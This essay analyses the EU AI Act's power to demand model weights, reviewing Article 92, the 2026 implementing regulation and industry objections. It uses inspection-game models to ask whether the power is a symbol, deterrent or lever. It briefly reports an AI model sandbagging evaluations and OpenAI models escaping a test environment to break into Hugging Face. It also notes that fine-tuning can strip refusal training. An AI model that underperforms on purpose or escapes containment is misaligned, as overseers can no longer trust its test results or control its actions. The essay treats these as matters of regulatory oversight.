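# Legal powers to demand AI model weights: symbol, deterrent or bargaining lever?

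## What regulators may demand and what they would receive

A weight-access power is a public authority's legal power to make the developer of an AI model open the model's weights or source code to examination. The fullest example is Article 92 of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds this power and has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the Act's definitions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces beside the text, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are obvious examples. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops such a model and places it on the market.

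A regulator that demanded a model's weights would receive a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Learning anything from that file takes specialists, computing power and methods that are still immature. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". This makes it unclear why a legislature would want such a power or why a company would fear it.

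### Weights, source code and access levels

A large language model is a very long calculation. Text enters as lists of numbers, passes through many layers of arithmetic and comes out as a probability for each possible next word. Stripped of detail, one layer computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list arriving from the layer before, f is a simple fixed function, and W and b are tables of numbers. All the entries in all these tables together are the model's weights. No engineer chooses them. Training starts from random values and nudges them, over and over, in whatever direction makes the model's predictions a little better. The result is large but portable: 500 billion weights at two bytes each come to one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

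Source code is the set of human-readable programs that train or run the model. One program contains the instruction to multiply W by x, but not the values in W. Another contains the training procedure. An examiner with only the source code could learn a good deal about how the company designed and trained its model, but could not run the finished model. Anyone with the weights and the code that runs them can run the model and alter it.

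That is why companies guard weights so closely. BSA (2026), a software-industry association that counts OpenAI and Microsoft among its members, argued in its reply to a Commission consultation that weights are trade secrets under EU law and that hostile states and organised criminals want them. It cites a 2024 report by the research institute RAND that catalogued 38 ways of attacking them. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a new purpose, and a short round of fine-tuning can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A company cannot recall weights once they have leaked.

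BSA also overstates its case when it argues that compelled access "directly contradicts" the strict custody that regulators otherwise expect of developers. CCIA Europe (2026), another trade association, identifies the relevant duty as Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires providers of the riskiest models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A provider already lets some of its own engineers access the weights without breaching that duty, and it could admit an inspector on similar terms. The objection has more force against custody, where the agency holds a copy of the weights, than against supervised access, where the agency examines them on the provider's own systems.

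How much an examiner can learn depends on the level of access. Black-box access allows the examiner only to send inputs and see outputs, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word or the working notes a reasoning model writes before it answers. White-box access includes the weights and the internal states, which are the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs.

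Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, thinks the deepest level of access is useful. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) cites METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR warned in April 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging", that is, to a model underperforming on purpose. The example is slightly weaker evidence than Uuk suggests. By Uuk's own account, the testers lacked the model's internal reasoning, which a provider can share as text, at grey-box level, without handing over the weights.

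Better evidence comes from methods that do not work through an API. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that techniques built on gradients (measures of how much the output would change if an input changed slightly) need the model's weights. The usual substitutes query the model repeatedly with altered inputs. By default, the popular tool SHAP makes 500 queries to explain a single answer, and LIME, another popular tool, makes 5,000. But the same paper also presents a way to explain a model's decisions without its weights, so the list of things that only access to the weights can reveal may well shrink.

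### The EU power, step by step

The procedure starts with a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU's market or society. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

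The AI Office may evaluate the model itself as well as request information about it. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation, and on either ground the AI Office must first consult the Board, a body of member-state representatives. The first ground is to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act, when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to declare that model access is "only a measure of last resort", but the wording of Article 92 supports this only for compliance checks. The AI Office can investigate systemic risks without an alert and without an earlier request for information having failed.

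To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access to it "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Like a request for information, the access request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, along with its reasons and the fines for refusal. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing and safeguards, but is not required to. BSA asked for this dialogue to be compulsory, but the Commission did not include that in its later rules. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission nonetheless describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice and says it may turn to its formal powers where those dialogues are not sufficient.

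After a bad result, the European Commission may use *Article 93* to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request for mitigation has to rest on an Article 92 evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A request for withdrawal only has to meet the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", which is strange because withdrawal is the harsher step. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding against them.

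Published accounts disagree about the maximum fine for refusing access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for a provider that denies access or fails to answer a request for information, and 3 percent or €15 million for other breaches. The law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets a single maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, and item (d) in its list of punishable conduct is failure to give access for an evaluation under Article 92. Christoph's lower figures probably come from a neighbouring article. The penalty chart in *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists them under Article 99(5), which covers misleading information supplied to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products.

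For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover. Christoph puts this at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show intent or negligence and weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has no usable daily penalty. Article 101 mentions only in passing a "periodic penalty payment", which regulators use to wear down a company that keeps refusing. Uuk pointed out in April 2026 that neither the Act nor the Commission's draft rules specified when the Commission could impose such payments or how large they could be. The final rules don't either. A provider that would rather pay than open its model can therefore calculate in advance the most a refusal could cost.

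### What the implementing regulation adds

Article 92(6) requires the Commission to settle the practical details. It published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), followed on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the powers it regulates took effect.

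The regulation explicitly names model weights in its access power. Under Article 2, each access decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. Access may include APIs, "internal access", source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The list is open-ended, and access may extend to every level that the provider grants its own employees, or further. Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum speeds and volumes, so a provider could not, for example, offer an API too slow for the tests to finish.

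BSA complained that the draft did not tie the depth of access to the purpose of the evaluation. The final text now says that access "shall be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". "Appropriate" is a weaker standard than "necessary", but a provider could also invoke Article 78(2) of the Act, which CCIA Europe cites and which allows the AI Office to request only data that it strictly needs.

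The most contested clause lets the Commission require the provider to disable any logging that could track what the Commission does with the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation make this necessary. Uuk explains that a company that can watch the tests can adapt the model's behaviour to them. BSA reasonably objects that without logs, a provider cannot verify that the examiners used their access only for the stated purpose, and CCIA Europe adds that providers need logs for security and to meet other legal duties. This logging would be off while an outsider was handling the company's most valuable file. The Commission kept the clause but dropped what was, in effect, a power in the draft to have logging measures removed as well as disabled.

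The regulation does not specify where the weights would be kept during access. "Access to model weights" could mean custody or supervised access, and the Commission would have to choose between them when setting the conditions of each access decision. BSA wants the weights to stay with the developer. It notes that the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook whose signatories include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, permits API access, on-premise testing or secure hardware for outside evaluators and does not require signatories to give them the weights.

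The Commission may also appoint independent experts to examine models on its behalf. It can choose them after an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. It must first consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider, and what contracts the two have had over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols for as long as they serve. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert. Providers may now submit reasoned observations, but they cannot veto an appointment. The bar for ending one is high, since the Commission may do so if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

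The Commission may also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can go as far as keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding of infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. CCIA Europe argues that this power exceeds the Act, which it reads as allowing such orders against AI systems (finished products) but not against the models inside them. It also argues that a provider gets no hearing beforehand. Uuk, by contrast, calls the power "indispensable". The power could matter in a dispute over weights because a refusal to open a model might itself count as the infringement, though the Commission would still have to show the urgency.

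In ordinary proceedings a provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the conduct if it continues. That period restarts when the Commission requests information, requests access to evaluate a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. An access request therefore gives the Commission more time even if nobody analyses the model. However often the period restarts, it ends after ten years, not counting any time the case is before the Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

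### Could a provider contest the step from source code to weights?

Article 92 mentions "source code" but not "weights". This can hardly be an oversight about terminology, because Article 53 of the same Act includes an exemption for certain open-source models whose "parameters, including the weights" are public. Annex VII, on the certification of high-risk AI systems, is a closer parallel. It allows a notified body to examine a system's trained models, "including its relevant parameters", but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

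A provider's lawyer could argue that Article 92 does not cover parameters, because it names "source code" but not parameters, whereas the legislators named parameters explicitly, and attached conditions, where they wanted an examiner to see them. The Commission cannot fill the gap alone, since an implementing regulation may not go beyond the law it implements. CCIA Europe used this limit to argue against interim measures, and the same reasoning applies here. BSA applied it to the access list, which in its view "goes considerably further" than the Act.

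The Commission's answer looks stronger. Article 92(3) provides access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", with APIs and source code only as means of access, and without its weights there is no model to evaluate. The phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is also broad, and the word "including" shows that source code is only one example. Even BSA describes the wording as "deliberately open-ended", though it says the purpose of the evaluation limits it.

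Uuk welcomed the naming of weights partly because it "limits the risk of protracted legal battles", but it may only change what the battles are about. The Commission's reading of the Act does not bind the EU courts. A provider could ask them to annul an access decision and argue in the same case that Article 2 of the regulation is unlawful. Such an action does not normally suspend the decision, so the provider would have to comply in the meantime or risk a fine. The provider could instead refuse access and challenge any fine.

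Its best argument would probably be that the demand was disproportionate because the Commission did not need the weights in this case, whatever it may demand in general. Analytic capacity, meaning the staff, money, computing power, secure premises and methods an agency needs to learn something from what it receives, therefore matters legally as well as practically. The Commission would find it hard to defend a demand for weights as appropriate to the objectives of an evaluation if nobody working for it could do anything with them.

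### Other laws

The Act is stricter with national authorities. Under *Article 74* (European Commission edition), a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, may see the source code of a high-risk AI system only on a reasoned request and if two conditions hold. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 74(13) does not mention weights. On paper, the Act therefore protects the code of a CV-screening program better than that of a frontier model.

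The plainest wording in the United States is in a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply the materials the programme needs on request, which may include the underlying code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, a kind of continuing pressure that the EU rules lack. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and it will have no legal force unless Congress passes it.

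The two best-known state laws rely on documents instead. California's SB 53, of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires written safety protocols, and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives officials a right to inspect the model. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer secures the weights of models it has not released.

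### Signal, deterrent or lever

The Commission may thus demand nearly everything a provider's own engineers can access. If it could analyse only a little of that material, what would the power be for?

Legislators or the Commission might intend the power to demand model weights as a political signal, to show voters or companies that the state is acting on AI. It could serve that purpose even if nobody believed that officials would find anything in the weights.

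A deterrent has to change what companies do. A provider that thinks officials may one day inspect its model takes more care over its safety testing, or reports the results more honestly, and so commits fewer breaches. This requires the provider to expect that a breach would be discovered, or at least that an inspection would burden it in some way.

The power to demand weights serves as a bargaining lever when a provider concedes something else, such as a fuller safety report or earlier access for testers, so that the Commission will not insist on the weights. This works only if the demand is unwelcome. It can be unwelcome even if the Commission would learn nothing from the weights, because a leak from a badly guarded copy would harm the company just as much either way.

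A legal power to demand model weights can be a symbol, a deterrent, a bargaining lever, or several of these at once, but the evidence for each is different. Evidence that it is a symbol should appear in what politicians say about it, and evidence that it deters should appear in how providers behave before anyone has asked them for anything. Evidence that it is a bargaining lever would be concessions that a provider made once a demand seemed likely and would not have made otherwise.

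## The view that the power is mainly a political signal

Governments sometimes pass a law mainly so that voters will see them pass it. The American political scientist Murray Edelman developed a theory about this, starting with the regulation of business. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) tried to explain why people with a strong interest in regulation so often go quiet about it. Edelman argued that the statute itself reassures them. People see that a law against monopolies exists, assume that somebody is enforcing it and turn to other things, while the companies stay involved and bargain over what the law will mean in practice. *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) extended the argument to politics as a whole. The historian Robert Morstein-Marx describes the theory as a model of how democratic regimes can flourish while their policies keep failing to bring voters lasting benefits.

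In "The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation" (1990), the legal scholar John Dwyer made a narrower charge, calling parts of the US Clean Air Act "more symbolic than functional". Giovinazzo explains in *Defending Overstatement* (2006), a reply to such critics, that Congress had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make the air free of risk without explaining how. One section of the law, which Graham examines in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, required the EPA to list hazardous pollutants and then write very strict rules for each one within short deadlines, but it led to very little regulation.

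A third idea comes from research on poor countries. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked why some states stay weak through decades of reform. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which a state copies the outward form of a capable institution without its function. In a later chapter, also called *Looking like a state*, they describe this as "looks like" substituting for "does". The 2012 paper cites a 1996 survey of rural schools in several Indian states, which found 48 percent of teachers absent. The state had schools and employed teachers, but often nobody was teaching.

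These theories suggest four signs that a power is symbolic. If Edelman is right, legislators pass such a power when its subject is prominent, and the companies it binds do not resist because it does not harm their interests. The work on mimicry suggests that the state will not provide enough money to carry out the power as written, and Dwyer's account suggests that the agency will not use it.

### How source code entered the Act

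Trade officials were arguing about source code before the AI Act existed. Many trade agreements bar their signatories from requiring access to source code, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) explains. In January 2021 Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, warned members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and the Commission that the EU's position on source code in world trade talks could obstruct its own future AI rules. The University of Amsterdam reported the warning in *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

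The Commission proposed the Act that April. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes internal documents that Irion later obtained. They show that the Commission's trade department made several requests about the draft to its digital department. Because of a digital trade agreement, the Commission narrowed the access that public authorities and outside auditors would have. Some of the earliest resistance therefore came from within the Commission, which now holds the Article 92 power.

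The Council of the EU (2022), where national governments negotiate, next worked on changes to clarify how much access market surveillance authorities should have to information, particularly source code. Business groups wanted limits on this access. The Polish Confederation Lewiatan's *EU AI Act* (2023), an employers' paper, asked negotiators to ensure that trade secrets and source code were "adequately protected". BSA argued in 2023 that access would endanger trade secrets and demand "a very high level of technical understanding", as Newman reports in *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access* (2024). The industry was thus pointing to the regulators' lack of expertise three years before the powers began. By October 2023, according to Agence Europe's *More and more technical meetings to try to make progress*, the negotiators had compromised on market surveillance but still had to settle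 access to source code.

All this concerned national authorities and high-risk AI systems, which Article 74 now covers. The power over general-purpose models has a shorter history. Agence Europe's *AI Act European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes the dispute in late 2023 over how to regulate these models. One proposal was to leave them to a code of conduct, with no European sanctions at first. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code but also wanted binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risks.

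The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November from the Council's presidency, lists twelve issues for the final political negotiation, due on 6 December. "Access to source code" is one of them, listed separately from general-purpose models and from governance. On 28 November the presidency circulated a draft of what became Article 92, in a second note with the same title. The draft already contained the two grounds for an evaluation, the optional structured dialogue and fines for refusing access. But it did not mention source code, and it allowed access only through APIs or "other appropriate technical means and tools enabling remote access".

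In the final Act, "including source code" replaces "enabling remote access". The old phrase pointed to supervised access, and without it Article 92 no longer rules out custody. The Council's November papers do not show who proposed the change. A plausible guess is that negotiators carried the words over from the dispute about high-risk systems, which was still going on. PYMNTS's *Europe’s AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models*, citing Reuters, reported that access to source code remained an obstacle after lawmakers had reached a provisional deal on general-purpose models. Questions about that access remained when the text went to governments in January 2024, according to MLex's *Final draft of EU's AI Act goes to governments for review*.

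The negotiators also split a clause that had treated restricting or withdrawing a model as one kind of mitigation. In the November draft, any mitigation required an evaluation that had raised serious concern. The final Act lists withdrawal separately, which is why withdrawal now has the looser condition. This change seems more likely to have come from haste than from strategy.

This history gives the signal view some support. Negotiators strengthened the wording within a few weeks, and the presidency's note contains no estimate of what an inspection would require. The presidency did write that the AI Office, as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models, "would become an international reference point for AI governance". This was in a restricted note to national ambassadors, so it was not itself a message to voters, but it shows that the presidency saw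 prestige as a benefit of the new office.

### Article 92 against the four marks

AI's prominence when the negotiators wrote the power, a year after the release of ChatGPT, is weak evidence that the power is mainly a political signal. Almost any law on a new technology is written when that technology is prominent, including laws that work. The naming of weights also fits the signal view badly, because a politician seeking public approval for threatening to open up ChatGPT would have chosen a more visible place to do it. The word appeared in draft procedural rules in March 2026, where its first audience was specialists. Bertuzzi (2026) reported on the draft in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* for MLex, a subscription service on regulation.

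The signal view is strongest on funding. Five MEPs from different political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the AI Office's "resourcing trajectory" did not appear to match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang reached a similar view in The New York Times in September, after more than 20 interviews, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. They describe the Act as a former blueprint that has become a cautionary tale, and say that tight budgets and an AI safety unit of only about 40 people have hampered enforcement. Fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to regulate more heavily.

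Pritchett and colleagues use the term "premature load bearing" for giving a young organisation tasks that are too complex too soon. The AI Office may be an example. In April 2026, less than four months before the powers began, legislators were still negotiating how the AI Office and national authorities would divide the supervision of AI systems whose developer had also built the underlying model (Council of the EU, 2026).

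The timing of other changes also supports the signal view. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began six days later. A cynic would say that the EU kept a dramatic power that costs nobody anything until the Commission uses it, while deferring rules that cost many companies money.

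As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not used the power, and critics quickly noticed. After a series of hacking incidents, Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP and ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to a POLITICO report cited by Uuk. In the best-known incident, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Think tanks, MEPs and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that month urging the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arose. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has since said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules.

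This criticism confirms that people who follow the law closely see a gap between its wording and its enforcement. But it also counts against the view that the power is mainly a signal, because Edelman's mechanism requires the law to quieten those who wanted it, and Voss and Benifei have not gone quiet. Both also signed the May letter. If Article 92 was meant to soothe the Parliament's AI specialists, it failed. It may have soothed the wider public, the group Edelman mostly wrote about, but the critics offer no evidence of that.

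Industry groups have plainly resisted Article 92, which counts against the view that it is mainly symbolic. BSA and Lewiatan objected to source-code access in 2023, and in 2026 BSA and CCIA Europe went through the draft procedural rules clause by clause. Objections alone are weak evidence, because lobbyists object to most things and a consultation reply takes little effort, but the detail of these objections is informative. The associations argued about logging, the choice of experts and where the weights would be held, and companies that expected no real inspections would have had little reason to care about such things.

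The Commission's implementing regulation also counts against pure symbolism, though less than it first appears. Article 92(6) obliged the Commission to write rules of some kind, and an institution that only imitated enforcement could also write detailed procedures, because they are easy to produce. The content of the rules is better evidence. They include minimum speeds for access and a power to stop the provider from watching the tests, which address problems that arise only once an evaluation has begun. This suggests that somebody at the Commission had thought about how an evaluation would work in practice, but it does not show that the Commission has the staff to carry one out.

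Article 92 therefore resembles a symbolic power in its funding and, so far, in its lack of use, but companies have not treated it as symbolic. The signal view explains rather well why legislators created the power before the capacity to use it, but poorly why the Commission added weights to the list in a technical regulation and kept them there despite the industry's objections.

### Why non-use proves so little

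Lack of use is nearly worthless as evidence on its own, although it looks like the most damning of the four marks. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that Article 92 is a dead letter and that it is a perfect deterrent. The Commission would never make an access decision in either case, because a dead letter is a power it cannot or does not want to use, and a perfect deterrent makes every provider behave well enough to avoid one. A year without an access decision should therefore leave the observer exactly as undecided as before, and so should four months.

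An agency's failure to use a power is informative when it had an obvious occasion to use it. If the agency leaves the power unused through one clear breach after another, the power is probably not deterring anybody. The Hugging Face break-in is a poor test of this, despite looking like an obvious occasion, because it happened before the Commission's powers began. Satariano and Kang also point out that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos also began before the Commission could compel anything.

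The funding gap is better evidence because the two theories predict different things about it. A government that wanted only the signal would have no reason to pay for inspectors, while one that wanted deterrence would. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that chooses how much to spend on visible compliance and how much on actually reducing harm. The second choice depends on how likely it is that evidence against the company will surface. When detection is weak and customers cannot easily switch to a rival, the company meets the visible requirement but does too little about the harm. In the paper's worked example, it makes 0.23 units of effort to reduce harm, where 0.60 would be best for society. Independent audits and easier switching together raise its effort to 0.60. These numbers are illustrative. In the model, the company responds to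 its exposure to an audit, and a right of access that nobody can exercise adds little.

### Signals that have effects

A political signal can change what other governments do, or what the same government does later. A power therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because it is symbolic, although people who call a power symbolic usually mean to dismiss it.

The presidency hoped the EU's law would become an "international reference point". If other countries copied Article 92, providers would face demands for access in many places, and some of those countries might be better equipped to analyse what they received. But the EU's own trade policy could make the power harder to copy. Its free trade agreement with India restricts regulators' access to source code, and Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* points out that the EU had already equipped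 itself with strong oversight powers. The agreement therefore limits India's ability to copy one of the powers that might make the EU's law worth copying. However, such clauses typically protect source code, and model weights are not source code, so a government bound by one might still be free to demand weights, depending largely on how the agreement defines its terms.

Second, a legislature may be committing its government to building capacity later. Giovinazzo defends the Clean Air Act on roughly these grounds. The Act requires the EPA to set national air quality standards based on health, without considering cost. For pollutants such as ozone, which may do harm at any concentration, a literal reading would require a limit of zero and the closure of every factory. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court in 2001 to let the EPA weigh costs, and the Court unanimously refused.

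Giovinazzo argues that Congress deliberately overstated its goal because it expected massive resistance. The EPA cannot use cost or uncertainty as a reason not to act, but it and the states can be practical in how they carry out the standards. Giovinazzo gives carbon dioxide as a counterexample. In 2003, the EPA declared that the Act did not cover it at all. A federal appeals court upheld the agency's refusal to regulate in 2005, and the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2007. Graham's example of hazardous pollutants is a warning against strict wording, which seems to have made the agency slower in that case.

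The argument applies only partly to Article 92. The Clean Air Act had force because it gave the EPA a duty to act, and people could sue when the agency failed to do so. Under Article 92, the AI Office "may" conduct evaluations but does not have to, so it would be hard to take the Commission to court for not making a demand.

The closest thing to a duty is elsewhere in the Act, in Article 64, which says the Commission "shall develop Union expertise and capabilities" in AI. This wording was already in the November 2023 draft. It sets no amount or deadline, so it would be hard to enforce in court, but politicians can use it to press the Commission. The five MEPs who wrote in May 2026 did something similar when they compared the AI Office's resources with the tasks the law had given it. The power gave them a standard to judge those resources by, but it does not oblige the Commission to meet that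 standard.

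## The view that the power deters breaches

A provider knows far more about its model than the Commission does. Its own staff run the safety tests, choose which results to report and write the documentation, and usually nobody outside the company repeats the work. The case for deterrence is that Article 92 makes it riskier for a provider to exploit this advantage. The Commission may one day examine the model as closely as the company's engineers can, and it might then discover a skipped test or an invented result. A prudent company would therefore prefer to run the test and report it truthfully.

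Economists and arms-control analysts have worked on arguments of this kind since the 1960s. In their models, deterrence requires, among other things, an inspector who can detect breaches.

### The provider's calculation

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. The expected benefit of an offence is

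pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. For an offender who cares only about the average sum of money, this comes to Y − pf. The offence pays as long as Y is larger than pf.

For an AI provider, the probability of punishment has two parts. Let a be the examination rate, the chance that the Commission examines a given provider in a given year. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that an examination finds a breach that is really there. F is the fine, and G is what the provider gains from the breach, for example by releasing a model some months earlier. The threat deters the breach if

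a × d × F > G.

In an invented example, a breach is worth €20 million and the fine is €300 million, the ceiling for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If examiners find half of the breaches at the providers they examine, the examination rate must exceed 20 ÷ (0.5 × 300), or 13.3 percent, which is about two providers in fifteen. If they find only one breach in ten, the rate must exceed 66.7 percent, or ten providers in fifteen.

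Because the three factors multiply, a higher fine could in principle make up for poor analysis, but the Act caps the fine. At a detection rate of 0.05, even examining every provider every year would not deter the breach, because the expected fine would be only €15 million.

People also seem to respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. Becker reported that judges commonly believed this, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 146 leading German cyclists and track and field athletes, who rated better laboratory methods as the most effective of 14 measures against doping and fines as significantly less effective. Companies differ from athletes, but both know that inspectors often miss violations.

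### The inspector's calculation

Becker's condition takes the examination rate as given. In practice an agency decides whom to examine, and each examination costs money. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to inspect and the other whether to break the rules. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to studies of arms control and survey its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

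The simplest version concerns bus and train tickets. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, according to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. If every passenger paid, checking tickets would waste money and the operator would stop. Passengers would then stop paying, and checks would become profitable again. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. Munich's actual checking rate was close to the fare divided by the fine.

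The Commission does not live off its fines, so the fine has to be replaced on its side by V, the value it puts on catching a breach. Let C be the cost of an examination and b the breach rate, the share of providers breaking the rules. An examination is worth its cost if b × d × V is greater than C. The game settles where the two are equal:

b = C ÷ (d × V).

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that an examination costs €2 million and the Commission values each breach it catches at €20 million.

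| Detection rate | Examination rate needed to deter | Breach rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 26.7% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 0.05 | no rate is enough | 100% |

At a detection rate of 0.1, examining a provider that is certainly in breach yields €2 million of value on average, which equals the cost of the examination. At any lower rate, the Commission would do better not to examine anyone, and providers can work this out too.

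The fine does not appear in the formula for the breach rate. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent who reacts, such as the police, like something that does not, such as the weather. If the penalty for speeding goes up, the police can patrol less, and as many drivers speed as before. In the example, with a detection rate of 0.5, a fine ten times as high would cut the examination rate from 13.3 percent to 1.3 percent and leave the breach rate at 20 percent. High fines therefore cannot make up for weak analysis in this game, although the fine must be large enough for some examination rate to deter breaches.

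The numbers should not be taken too literally. If the Commission valued catching a really dangerous breach at €200 million, the breach rate at a detection rate of 0.1 would be 10 percent instead of 100. Other researchers also dispute the result about fines. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models a population of limited size, in which chance can eliminate a type of behaviour. High and light penalties both suppress crime in this model, while penalties in between carry the most risk. But when inspectors are extremely rare, the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start, compared with the ratio of inspection cost to reward, and not on the penalty or the gain from crime. The AI Office resembles this case only loosely, because the model has a few inspectors facing a crowd and the AI Office faces a small number of companies that it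 knows by name.

Weak analysis can also produce false accusations. Avenhaus shows that false alarms can make full compliance unstable even if inspections cost nothing. Because a false alarm also harms the inspector, the inspector would stop checking a party that always complied, and that party would then have a reason to break the rules. False alarms also weaken the threat, because honest providers sometimes pay the fine too. In the invented example, suppose that examiners wrongly find a breach at one honest provider in ten and that the fine is the same. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 0.5, the difference is 0.4, and the examination rate needed rises to 16.7 percent. With a detection rate of 0.1, the difference is zero, and the threat has no deterrent effect. The provider's right to reply and to go to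 court should make such mistakes rarer, but immature methods make them more likely.

### Promising to inspect

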